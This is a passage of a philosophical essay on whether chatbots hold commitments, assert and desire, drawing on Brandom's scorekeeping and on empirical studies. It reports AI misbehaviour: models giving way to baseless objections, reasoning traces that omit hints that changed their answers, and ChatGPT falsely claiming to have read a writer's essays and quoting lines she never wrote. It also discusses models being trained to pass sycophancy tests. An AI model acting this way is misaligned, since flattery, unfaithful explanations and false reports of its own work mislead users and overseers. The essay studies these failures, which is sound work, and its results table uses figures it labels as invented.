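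In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, understand this. They built sentences from 200 statements and asked whether a speaker called Robin was making sense. Like people, the models overall accepted Moore's sentences more often than outright contradictions and less often than ordinary remarks. Rewording the sentences didn't raise acceptance. When Robin was reading the first half from a worksheet and adding a comment, acceptance rose by 53 points with reasoning on and 40 with it off. It rose much less for sentences that she wasn't reading. The models were therefore responding to whether she had asserted anything.

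Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models apply the same standard to what they say themselves. They described situations and asked each model what it could say in them. They also gave each model sentences and asked what situation the speaker might be in. The two sets of answers didn't match. Suppose Robin has good evidence that it's raining but still believes that it isn't. The models answered that in her place they would say only that it wasn't raining, but they also answered that someone in that situation might say Moore's sentence. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

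The traces are good evidence that the models drew on what they had read about Moore. The mismatch is weaker evidence, because a listener has to allow for people who say things she wouldn't say herself. Still, if a model recognises a norm in others' assertions but doesn't follow it in its own, it has learned to describe the practice but not to take part in it.

Consistency is harder to maintain as an exchange goes on. Nikeghbal and colleagues cite several studies in which models became more likely to give way over repeated turns. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), models took turns offering counterexamples to a definition and repairing it. At the start, 69% of the counterexamples were valid, but from the sixth onwards only 17% to 30% were. Giving the models the full history of the exchange made almost no difference. Some of the decline is to be expected, because a definition that has survived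 five repairs is harder to refute. But the models' definitions also grew longer without becoming more accurate, so the models were often repairing faults that didn't exist.

### Recognising a defeater

Brandom expected defeasible inference to be the hardest ability for machines. The counterexample game tests something close to it, but a counterexample refutes a definition for good, while a defeater blocks a conclusion in one case and leaves the general rule in place. For example, once we learn that Pingu is a penguin, we can't infer that he flies from his being a bird, but we can still accept that birds fly.

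Alina Leidinger, Robert van Rooij and Ekaterina Shutova used such generalisations in *Are LLMs Classical or Nonmonotonic Reasoners?* (2024). The seven models they tested often reasoned about exceptions much as people do. But the models also changed their verdict on a generalisation such as "Birds fly" after reading that owls fly, which supports it, or that lions have manes, which is irrelevant. A competent reasoner must recognise defeaters and also keep a conclusion when new information gives no reason to change it.

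The museum example is a simple way to test both halves on newer models. A tester starts with "Today is a weekday" and asks whether the museum is probably open. She then mentions the public holiday, the special opening and the burst pipe, one at a time, and the answer should change each time. In between, she adds that it is raining, or that the museum has a new logo, and the answer should stay the same. A model that merely reacts to the latest message will change its answer in both cases, so it will pass only the first half of the test.

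This is a more modest achievement than the one Brandom had in mind. The tester has pointed out each possible defeater, but in ordinary life a speaker also has to notice for herself when something she learned an hour ago undermines what she is about to say. To test that, the user should mention the holiday early in a long conversation about something else, perhaps while complaining that his bank is shut.

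### Whether the stated reason did any work

MacFarlane objected to scorekeeping because Tom could regain his entitlement to call an apple ripe by citing its colour, even if the colour had nothing to do with why he called it ripe. Researchers can test language models for this by changing one thing in the prompt and seeing whether the answer and the stated reason change together.

Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations cited the content of the question and didn't mention the pattern. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*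 (2025). They put a hint about the answer in the prompt and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

So a stated reason can leave out what determined the answer, but it is sometimes a fair guide to what went wrong. In Nguyen and Salim's experiment, models that checked the facts in their reasoning traces acknowledged only 25.1% of users' false beliefs, against 75.8% for the others. This comparison alone is weak evidence that the checking caused the error, because the wording of the question might have caused both. But when the researchers told the models to check the facts or not to, the answers changed as one would expect from the traces.

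*“Reasoning” models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, a talk abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that such experiments do not test for inference as philosophers understand it. Researchers have mostly treated faithfulness as a pattern of inputs and outputs, it says, while philosophers have asked whether a thinker draws her conclusion *because* she takes the evidence to support it. The abstract also acknowledges that this philosophical tradition risks making inference too intellectual. People often fail the same standard, since they sincerely give reasons for choices that something else explains. For practical purposes, a scorekeeper needs to know whether the model will give up a claim if its stated reason turns out to be false. A tester can find out by refuting the reason and changing nothing else.

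### One answer from Claude

In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applied Brandom's account to a chatbot. In November 2025 he asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He found four commitments in the answer: that adults should generally be free to choose their relationships, that AI companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort", that they carry risks such as dependency, and that regulation is therefore better than a ban.

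Muhammad then tested these commitments in two ways. First he asked Claude to reconsider using harsher terms, including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude accepted the terms but kept its conclusion, arguing that societies regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad objects that the appeal to free choice is much weaker if companies manipulate lonely people, and Claude didn't return to that appeal. Next he stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude said that this would conflict with its earlier claims and that prohibition would become "more defensible" if the harm were severe and widespread. But it never said that its claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that Claude talked about revising its view but didn't quite do so.

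The first probe supports Muhammad better than the second. In the first, Claude left a gap in its argument by not explaining why this sort of manipulation calls only for regulation. In the second, the evidence doesn't contradict the claim that Muhammad wanted withdrawn, because something can comfort people and still harm them in the long run, as cigarettes do. He had also only stipulated the studies. A speaker who works out what would follow from a supposition hasn't committed herself to it, and a careful speaker might not commit herself until she had seen the studies. Muhammad replies that Claude used its caution to avoid ever taking up the new claim. Real studies, with details Claude could examine, would have shown whether he was right.

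Claude's hedging may also be a matter of style. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 75 essays by language models with 150 by people. Hedges without a specific reason for doubt were twice as dense in the models' essays. But Bakhshi's prompts may explain part of the difference, because they told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, while the people wrote for magazines and websites without any such instruction.

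Muhammad calls his test tiny and doesn't present it as a benchmark. A single conversation can show that a certain kind of failure happens, and it can show other researchers how to identify commitments in a text. It can't show how often the failure occurs, because the same prompts might have produced a clean withdrawal on another day, or whether the topic, the wording or the model was responsible. Muhammad concedes that many people would have answered his prompts much as Claude did, but replies that others can hold a person to her words later, and that the revision binds her from then on. That may be true, but three prompts in one conversation couldn't test it.

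### A test with three follow-ups

To separate giving way from responding to reasons, a tester needs to try different objections against the *same* claims. She could proceed as follows:

1. She asks the model a range of questions and collects 200 claims, each with the reason the model gives for it.
2. For each claim she writes a good objection, which would defeat the reason, and a bad one, which has no bearing on it. The two should match in length, tone and confidence. Independent judges confirm which is which.
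3. She makes three copies of each conversation, all ending with the claim. In the first she repeats the question, in the second she gives the bad objection, and in the third the good one.
4. She counts a withdrawal only if the model stops asserting the claim. An apology followed by the same claim doesn't count.
5. A few messages later she asks something that depends on the claim, such as what time to arrive at the museum.

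Suppose the model withdraws 8 claims when she just asks again, 76 after a bad objection and 142 after a good one. These figures, and those for two other systems in the table, are invented to show how to read the results.

| Result (invented figures) | Model under test | A system that gives way to anyone | A system that hardly ever gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn when asked again | 8 of 200 (4%) | 8 of 200 (4%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
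| Withdrawn after a bad objection | 76 of 200 (38%) | 184 of 200 (92%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Withdrawn after a good objection | 142 of 200 (71%) | 190 of 200 (95%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| Effect of bad objections | 34 points | 88 points | 2 points |
| Sensitivity to reasons | 33 points | 3 points | 3 points |

The 4% is a baseline, since a model's choice of words is partly random and it will sometimes change an answer for no reason. Subtracting this from 38% gives the effect of bad objections, 34 points. So in about a third of cases, the model drops a claim because somebody objected, though the objection gave it no reason to. Subtracting 38% from 71% gives the model's sensitivity to reasons, 33 points. The presence of an objection moved this model about as much as the quality of the objection did.

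If a tester reported only how often systems withdrew after good objections, the system that gives way to anyone would rank first, at 95%. If she reported only how often they withdrew after bad ones, the stubborn system would rank first with the lowest rate, 3%. Both systems have a sensitivity to reasons of 3 points, so the content of an objection has little effect on whether they withdraw.

The totals don't show what happened to individual claims. Suppose the model withdrew 70 of them after either objection, 72 only after the good one, 6 only after the bad one, and 52 after neither. This breakdown fits the totals, and the model would have done what a good scorekeeper wants for 72 of the 200 claims, or 36%. The 58 claims that survived a good objection need a closer look, because the model may have been stubborn about some and found a fair reply to others that the judges had missed.

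The last step of the test, checking whether the model's later advice fits its withdrawals, matters as much as counting them. If the model withdraws its claim that the museum is open, then recommends arriving at two, the withdrawal was only verbal. If this happened with 71 of the 142 claims, half of the model's apparent responses to reasons would no longer count as such.

With 200 claims, chance alone could easily move the 38% or the 71% by six or seven points either way. So a model with a sensitivity of 33 points clearly differs from one with 3, but not from one with 30.

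### How such tests mislead

The wording of an objection can change a test's result more than the ability being tested does. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, gave 18 openly available models false statements, such as the claim that London is the capital of France, in 19 styles. "Remember that London is the capital of France" persuaded the models more than most other versions, and so did a tone suited to small children. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" persuaded them less. Discounting a brother's opinion is sensible, but an instruction to remember something is no evidence for it. If a tester writes her bad objections as commands and her good ones as reports of what somebody thinks, she will underestimate how well the model responds to reasons. She should write each objection in several ways and report how much the results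 vary.

A model may also have learned the test during training. Zheng and colleagues' models recognised Moore's paradox, and questions from well-known collections have often appeared in training data along with their answers. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) notes that models pass standard stories about false beliefs but fail when researchers make small changes to them. New items help, but a new story with the old structure may still resemble the training data. Safer tests use facts that didn't exist during training, such as the opening hours of an invented museum.

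Developers who know that testers will count how often a model gives way to "Are you sure?" can also train it to pass by rewarding it for standing firm. Ma and colleagues' experiments show the risk that a model will then score better on sycophancy tests while becoming worse at admitting its mistakes. A test that includes both good and bad objections is harder to pass in this way, but a developer could still train the model on the testers' particular style of objection. The testers would have to keep some of their items secret and replace them regularly.

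A model's score can't be interpreted without results from people. A sensitivity of 33 points may not be low by human standards, since people also give way to confident strangers and cling to claims they should drop. The FANToM scores are easier to interpret because graduate students answered the same questions. Even then, equal scores may hide a difference. For example, a person and a model might both keep 62% of their claims when given bad objections, but the person might keep the claims she knows most about, while the model keeps those it happened to phrase firmly. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence.

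### What a perfect score would leave undecided

If a model withdrew a claim when, and only when, it met a good objection, and followed through on each withdrawal later in the conversation, Sambrotta could still say that it simulates a speaker who treats reasons as binding. He would then have to explain what the simulation lacks, because the usual evidence of simulation is that it breaks down when someone varies the circumstances.

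A more serious limit is that the test only checks whether the model answers for its own claims, while a member of a community of reason-givers also holds others to theirs. A model could get a perfect score without ever asking the user how he knows that the museum closes on holidays. In a further test, the user could make claims, some with good reasons and some with none, and the tester would count how often the model asks for a missing reason and how often it accepts a good one. She would also check whether the model notices when the user goes back on something he conceded earlier.

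A model that passed both tests would still not meet all the requirements in Brandom's 2019 lectures, where a commitment is actual only if each party recognises the other's authority. In an experiment, the tester's objections are scripted. She already knows whether the museum is open, and she won't change her plans whatever the model says. The model may respond to her as a member of a community of reason-givers should, but she does not recognise its authority to make claims.

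## Deciding who or what holds the commitment

A tester who did want to recognise a model's authority would have to decide what she was recognising. Suppose Ana and Ben each start a new conversation with the same chatbot and ask whether the museum will be open on the next public holiday. The chatbot tells Ana that it will and Ben that it won't. If one speaker made both claims, that speaker isn't entitled to either, so Ana has reason to doubt the answer she got because of a conversation she has never seen. If each conversation is a separate speaker, the two speakers disagree, but neither has contradicted itself.

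So whether the chatbot has a coherent view about the museum depends on what "the chatbot" refers to. To hold a commitment, a thing has to last long enough for someone to challenge its claim. It must also be able to withdraw the claim, and to suffer some consequence if it neither defends nor withdraws it.

### What lasts through a conversation

The obvious candidate is the trained network, which developers usually mean by "the model". It lasts for months or years, so it would still exist when a challenge arrived. But Chalmers rejects it for three reasons, which *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises: it is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent description fits all its behaviour. The second reason matters most for scorekeeping. Ana's objection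 doesn't change the network's weights, so the network hasn't withdrawn anything. If developers later retrain it to give a different answer, the developers have made the correction, not the network.

A particular piece of hardware is no better a candidate for holding the commitment. A server in New York may process Ana's first message and one in Texas her second, and each may be handling many other conversations at the same time.

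In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers concludes that users talk to virtual entities, which he calls threads, tied to the memory of a conversation. Each step of a conversation runs on some copy of a model, and the next step receives the conversation so far. A thread is a chain of steps linked by this shared history. It persists when the conversation moves to other hardware or even to another model, as when a service sends an easy question to a fast model and the follow-up to one that reasons at length.

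This fits how people challenge claims. If the service switched models just before Ana objected, she would still expect an answer, and "A different network told you that" would be a poor one. But lasting through a conversation isn't enough for holding a commitment. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a forum post, repeats Chalmers's comparison of a thread to an online shopping cart, which computers around the world maintain, and a shopping cart doesn't owe anyone an explanation of what is in it. Chalmers credits threads only with "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing the belief, whether or not it really has one. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him as saying that these are "cheap" and that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them too.

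The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that any candidate lasts through even one conversation. He argues that successive steps share only a transcript and similar weights, too little to make them stages of one mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also carries forward the results of its earlier processing. When Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, predicts what follows the 101st token, it can draw on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 earlier tokens), each carrying 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin think this supports a narrower candidate than Chalmers's thread, namely one model's part in one conversation.

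Their reply is good evidence of continuity in processing, but commitments may not require that continuity. A clerk who takes over a complaint with only the file to go on can still honour what her predecessor promised, because both clerks act for the same office. A thread that inherits its commitments through a transcript is more like the office than like either clerk.

Congdon goes further than Birch. He expects that two models alternating tokens would still produce coherent text, and he suggests that threads, if they exist at all, last only a single token. A thread that brief couldn't answer a challenge, because it would end before the sentence did. If he's right, a chatbot's commitments must belong to something other than the process that produces its words.

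### Characters, memories and companies

A chatbot usually presents a character, such as a helpful assistant with a name. Shanahan describes chatbots as playing roles, perhaps many characters at once. Congdon points out that when a user tells a chatbot to play a villain, the beliefs it seems to hold change immediately. He asks whether the user is then talking to somebody else.

The assistant needn't withdraw what it said while playing a character, but it has to stand by its own claims when the role-play ends. Suppose it tells Ana that the museum will be open, then plays a villain who says the museum has burned down. When she ends the role-play and asks about her visit, it should still say that the museum will be open. If it instead advises her to stay at home because of the fire, the assistant wasn't a stable enough character to hold the commitment.

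Beckmann and Butlin report that such characters have a basis inside the network. Researchers have found directions in its internal activity that correspond to character traits, and training a model on only insecure code can make it behave like an "evil" character on unrelated subjects. Beckmann and Butlin therefore take two further candidates seriously: a character within one conversation, and a character wherever the model presents it. If the assistant is the same character everywhere, it contradicted itself when it answered Ana and Ben.

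A language model with memory and tools is a stronger candidate for holding the commitment. A system that stores what it told Ana can check the claim a week later, write to her and cancel her tickets. Milco objects in *Deontic Scorekeeping, Commitment Laundering, and the Ring of Gyges* that language models can't keep a commitment over time because they have limited context and no stable identity. Adding memory removes part of this objection, but Leighton noted that it doesn't make a system stand by what it retrieves.

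| Candidate | Does it last until a challenge? | Can it withdraw a claim? | What consequence could it suffer? | What happened with Ana and Ben? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Yes, until its developers retire it | No, because its weights stay the same | Retraining or retirement | One speaker contradicted itself |
| One conversation | Yes, while the user continues it | Yes, in what it writes next | The user stops relying on it | Two speakers disagreed |
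| Character | Only while the model keeps presenting it | Yes, if its later words reflect the change | Users come to distrust it | It depends on whether both met the same character |
| System with memory and tools | Yes, if its records survive | Yes, and it can correct messages and bookings | Loss of permissions or access | One speaker contradicted itself, if the conversations share a memory |
| Company | Yes | Yes, through its staff | Damages and lost customers | One speaker contradicted itself |

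The last column suggests a way to choose. Contradiction is a fault in a speaker because the speaker is supposed to resolve it. Nothing in Ana's conversation can detect what the chatbot told Ben, so it makes little sense to blame that conversation for the contradiction. A system that stores both answers can find and correct it, and so can the company. The holder of a commitment should therefore be no larger than whatever can notice and correct contradictions among its claims.

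Whoever or whatever holds the commitment need not be what has the belief. The company meets all three conditions most easily, but perhaps nobody who works there has ever thought about the museum. If some state explains why the chatbot told Ana to go, that state is in the processing of her conversation. Someone who explains the advice by saying "It believed the museum was open" should use "it" to refer to that conversation, even if she sends her complaint to the company.

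### Who makes the assertion

Philosophers who ask whether chatbots make assertions are partly asking whose claims these are. In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013), Philip Nickel accepts that a machine can compose original messages, but he treats them as proxy speech, for which law or convention makes somebody else responsible. A press officer who reads out a statement commits her minister in the same way. On this account, the machine doesn't have to believe what it writes, and neither does the company responsible for it, since a statement binds a minister even if he approved it without reading it.

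Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, quoted in Almotahari's *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025), ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it, but not when a computer makes the same announcement over the same loudspeaker. Proxy speech handles this example well because, on Nickel's account, the airport can be committed to the departure time in both cases.

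But users can argue with a chatbot in a way that passengers can't argue with a loudspeaker. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that we can't make sense of our dealings with chatbots unless we attribute responsibility to the chatbots themselves. It says we must therefore either broaden our notion of responsibility, which it favours, or deny that chatbots really speak. A less drastic option is to treat the chatbot as the one to question but not the one to sue, just as a customer can ask a clerk for a reason and send the bill to the clerk's employer.

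*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) explains conversations with chatbots as make-believe. Users pretend that somebody is speaking, but they can still learn from the words, much as scientists learn from an instrument. On this view, the chatbot's beliefs and commitments exist only within the pretence. This is plausible when a user talks to a chatbot playing a pirate, but harder to accept when she buys a plane ticket because of what a chatbot told her, unless people can pretend without noticing.

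In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne reject both proxy speech and make-believe. They compare chatbots with young children, who make "proto-assertions" before they can make full assertions. On this view, a chatbot could be partly committed to its own claims. The comparison also suggests that a chatbot may have partial beliefs, but it can't establish that a chatbot has any beliefs, because a child's early assertions come with perceptions and needs that a chatbot may lack.

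In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for making assertions. A system's outputs must have the function of describing things, and the people and systems it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model with only pretraining fails the first requirement because nothing has given its outputs that function, though training for correctness may do so. The second requirement is harder for a chatbot to meet, and comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms. Neither requirement involves belief, so a system could believe that the museum is open and still be unable to assert it, because nobody could sanction it for being wrong.

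Almotahari's own requirement is moral. He argues that a cooperative speaker respects her listener, in the sense that she is disposed to give his purposes their proper weight when she decides what to say. Anyone who benefits from this respect owes it in return. We don't owe it to present language models, he says, so they can't have it for us, and without it they can't pass on knowledge as people do when they assert something. They would therefore fail his requirement even if they had beliefs. But the argument depends on our being surer that we don't owe chatbots this respect than that they ignore our purposes. A user whose chatbot regularly works out what she needs may reasonably doubt that it ignores her purposes just because she doesn't owe it respect.

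Schlangen (2025) described the general difficulty in a keynote talk. If only persons can assert, one can argue that language models aren't persons and so don't assert, or that they do assert and so are persons. Choosing between these arguments requires independent grounds for deciding whether the models assert or whether they are persons.

### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

All these accounts assume that there is a claim for somebody to hold. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

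Their main example is Sita, who says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she has seen the animal, but everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say that her statement is false, although it would be true on the meaning her listeners naturally give it. So her intention helps to determine what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to every word, because any string of letters could mean something else under other conventions, and a speaker has to be using one set rather than another. The intentions needn't be conscious. It is enough that Sita's thought about the animal explains why she used the word.

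They argue that nothing similar explains a chatbot's words. The network receives text as numbered tokens and is trained to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has would be about which tokens follow which. People give the output an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced it, as they might with an ant's trail in the sand that happened to spell a sentence. People can learn from the output this way because the interpretation that best fits the question is often true.

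The argument about tokens is the weakest part. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that "bat" has the same vector (the list of numbers that stands for it) whichever meaning is intended. That is true when the word enters the network, but as Beckmann and Butlin explain, each layer then updates the vector with information from the surrounding text. By the later layers, "bat" can have a different vector in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that any vector is open to many interpretations, but so is activity in Sita's brain. Inferring what the network can believe from what it was trained to do also resembles the redescription fallacy.

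Other philosophers deny that the chatbot needs intentions. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) hold that the content of an AI system's outputs depends on its causal history. A name, for example, can refer to the main source of the information associated with it in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer was the main source for that name, a chatbot would be talking about the boxer even when it told another Muhammad his credit score. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also denies that chains of use link a chatbot's names to the people who bear them, but argues that the chatbot's outputs can still have meanings and truth-values, and appeals to the designers' intentions to explain this.

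Stone and Stojnić (2026) give a simpler reply in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, where they call meaning "a low bar". Human language depends on social conventions and largely mechanical processing, and even people sometimes produce words that don't match what they have in mind. So a chatbot's sentence can have its ordinary meaning even if nothing in the chatbot intends it.

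They illustrate this with a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It claimed to be reading "every word", though it hadn't retrieved the texts, and it quoted lines she had never written. We can call its claim to have read the essays false only if the words meant what they usually mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say the claim was false under the meaning Guinzburg gave it. But she didn't choose that meaning, and any English speaker would have understood the words as she did, which favours Stone and Stojnić.

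They deliberately leave aside whether a chatbot itself means what its sentences mean, so their view doesn't imply that ChatGPT believed it had read anything. In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau uses Brandom's terms to make the related point that a model can refer to the right things and still produce false or unstable claims. We therefore can't use a theory of reference to determine who is accountable for those claims. Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye were right, a company would still be responsible for its chatbot's output, just as a shop that displayed the ant's trail in its window as its opening hours would be responsible for that claim.

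### Whom people hold responsible

A Canadian tribunal had to decide whose claim a chatbot had made. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. According to another page of the site, the airline didn't give the discount after travel. When Air Canada refused to refund the difference, Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

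In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

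The tribunal thus attributed both the chatbot's statement and the policy that contradicted it to the airline. It didn't ask whether the chatbot believed what it wrote, because the answer wouldn't have affected the case. The airline was answerable for the statement even though perhaps nobody who worked there believed it.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia later reached the opposite result. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reader in the journalist's position, who had seen the warnings about errors and had grounds for doubt, couldn't reasonably have taken the output as a statement of fact. Air Canada, by contrast, had offered its chatbot to customers as a source of information about its own fares. So a company's responsibility for a chatbot's words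 depends partly on how it presents them, and if a disclaimer works, perhaps nobody is committed to them.

Companies also answer for what their systems do. At a hearing in Australia in October 2026, OpenAI answered for its agent's access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

Such cases do not show that machines hold no commitments, because courts look for someone who had a duty and can pay, and a chatbot has no money and cannot be sued. Employers often pay for false statements by their staff, but the employee still made the statement and usually believed it. Parents may pay for a window their daughter broke after promising not to play ball near the house, but the promise was hers.

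But the comparison with employees doesn't show that machines hold commitments. An employee who misleads customers can lose her job or her colleagues' trust, and she can see why. Butlin and Viebahn's second requirement is that something similar could happen to the system itself, so a fine paid by its owner doesn't count. Losing a permission might count, if the system could connect the loss with its mistake and act differently to regain it.

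In *Meta-Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues that AI systems can be accountable if they are strongly enough committed to the relevant norms, and he proposes a test that doesn't involve money. When a committed system's internal limits change, it changes its strategy to keep making the best use of its resources. The strength of its commitment depends on the limits at which it stops doing so. For example, an agent that was short of computing time might write shorter replies but still look up the refund rule before stating it. This would be evidence that it was committed to accuracy in general, but wouldn't yet show that it stood by what it had told a particular customer.

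To decide whether an airline or its AI agent holds a commitment, someone would have to watch what the agent does after a mistake. Suppose the agent tells a customer the wrong refund rule and reads the right one an hour later. If it writes to her without being asked, corrects what it said and reopens her request, it is treating the mistake as its own to fix, even though only the airline can pay her. If it just gives the next customer the right rule, only the airline is left to answer for what the agent told the first.

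## Attributing desires

When an airline's AI agent writes to a customer to correct what it said about a refund rule, an observer may say that it wants to put its mistake right. This attributes a desire to the agent. A belief is mistaken if it doesn't match the facts, but a desire isn't mistaken just because it is unfulfilled. Suppose one visitor believes that a museum is open on Mondays and another wants it to be. If the doors are locked on Monday, the first visitor is mistaken and should change her mind. The second is disappointed, but the locked doors don't show that he was wrong to want the museum open, and he may even campaign for longer hours.

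A tester can't check for desires by repeating the experiments in which models withdraw claims after good objections. She can prove to a model that the museum is shut on Mondays, but this gives the model no reason to stop wanting it to be open then. Brandom therefore has to explain what someone with a desire could be answerable for.

### Intentions as commitments to act

Brandom starts with intentions. In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning* (1998), which became the second chapter of *Articulating Reasons*, he distinguishes two kinds of commitment. Someone who believes that the museum is open is committed to the truth of that claim, while someone who intends to visit on Tuesday is committed to *making* it true that she visits on Tuesday. She can have this intention only if she knows what would count as carrying it out.

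An intention is less binding than a promise. She doesn't owe the visit to anyone in particular, and she can change her mind more or less without penalty. Until she does, she is committed to the necessary means, such as buying a ticket, and she isn't entitled to a second intention that rules out the first, such as spending all of Tuesday in another city.

Brandom compares acting with seeing. A good observer reliably responds to red things by acknowledging that they are red, and a competent agent reliably responds to acknowledging a practical commitment by doing what it requires. Brandom explains weakness of will as a failure of the second connection. A man who says "I should see a dentist" has attributed a commitment to himself but may not have acknowledged it. Only "I shall see a dentist" expresses the kind of acknowledgement that normally leads him to call one.

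On this account, beliefs come first. Practical reasoning needs beliefs as premises, but Brandom thinks he can explain how one claim supports another without mentioning action. Desire therefore requires a community because belief does, and a system could have beliefs without wanting anything. Robert Stalnaker's definition, which Goldstein and Levinstein quote, explains belief and desire in terms of each other, so if it is right, a chatbot without desires has no beliefs either. On his definition, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true.

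### The umbrella, the necktie and the gossip

Brandom explains desires through inferences that lead from beliefs to intentions. He gives three examples:

| Belief | Intention | For whom the inference is good |
|---|---|---|
| Only my umbrella will keep me dry | I shall open it | Anyone who prefers to stay dry |
| I work at a bank and am going to work | I shall wear a necktie | Anyone who works at the bank |
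| Repeating this gossip would harm someone to no purpose | I shall not repeat it | Everyone |

Suppose Ben thinks the first inference is a good one for Ana. He will then accept related inferences for her. If only standing under an awning will keep her dry, she has a reason to stand there, and if only staying in the car will, she has a reason to stay in the car. According to Brandom, accepting this whole family of inferences for Ana *is* attributing to her a preference for staying dry. Ben needn't accept them for himself, since he may enjoy walking in the rain.

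The necktie inference belongs to no such family. A bank clerk may also have a reason to comb his hair before work, but that comes from a different rule of the same job. Whether he has a reason to wear a necktie depends on whether the scorekeeper thinks he works at the bank. He can have that reason even if he hates neckties or has forgotten that his job starts today. The gossip inference doesn't depend on anyone's job or wishes. So the umbrella inference is the only one of the three that expresses a preference. The clerk may also want to keep his job, but that would give him a second reason, of the same kind as Ana's.

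### Whether a premise is missing

Followers of the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) think that all three inferences are incomplete. They think rain moves Ana to open her umbrella only because she wants to stay dry, so a full statement of her reasoning would include that desire. Davidson would complete the other two by adding that bank employees must wear neckties and that it is wrong to harm people for no purpose. Orthodox Humeans, as Brandom describes them, would also require the premises that the clerk wants to do what his job requires and that the person who has heard the gossip wants to avoid doing wrong.

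The umbrella inference seems to need a desire because it fails for someone who wants to get wet, like Gene Kelly in Brandom's example, singing and dancing in the rain. Brandom replies that this shows only that a contrary desire can defeat the inference, just as a lack of oxygen defeats the inference that a struck match will light. It doesn't follow that the desire to stay dry was a hidden premise. On Brandom's view, "I want to stay dry" works like "If it rains, the streets will be wet". A speaker uses each sentence to state openly that she accepts an inference she could already make without it.

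This answers the argument from Gene Kelly, but a woman who doesn't care whether she gets wet is a harder case. She has no contrary desire to defeat the inference, yet the rain seems to give her no reason to open an umbrella. Brandom can say that a scorekeeper who knows she is indifferent won't accept the inference for her. But then some feature of Ana makes the inference good for Ana and not for this woman, and a Humean will say that feature is what he meant by a desire. Brandom's point about logic doesn't rule out that desires are ordinary psychological states.

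Brandom's account also has trouble with desires that people reject. A smoker who is trying to quit may crave a cigarette and still deny that the craving gives her any reason to go to the shop. Brandom allows that one desire can outweigh another, but the smoker doesn't think her craving should count at all. She wants the cigarette without endorsing any inference towards getting it.

### Wants that need no defence

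Animals seem to want things in much the same way. The dog that scratches at the sofa to get its ball may also try reaching it from the side, then fetch its owner. It uses different means to the same end, as Ana does with the umbrella, the awning and the car, and nobody expects it to justify wanting the ball.

Brandom (2014) explains that Kant's point about people being responsible for their judgements also covers their intentional actions. That may be a good reason to deny that the dog has intentions in Brandom's sense, but it is a much weaker reason to deny that it has desires, because people often don't have to defend their desires either. A man who wants a coffee doesn't have to explain why. Brandom accepts that people can act intentionally without reasons, as long as they are capable of acting for reasons. The man has this capacity and the dog doesn't, but that doesn't show that his wanting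 a coffee is a different sort of state from the dog's wanting its ball. The community requirement is therefore even less plausible for desires than for beliefs.

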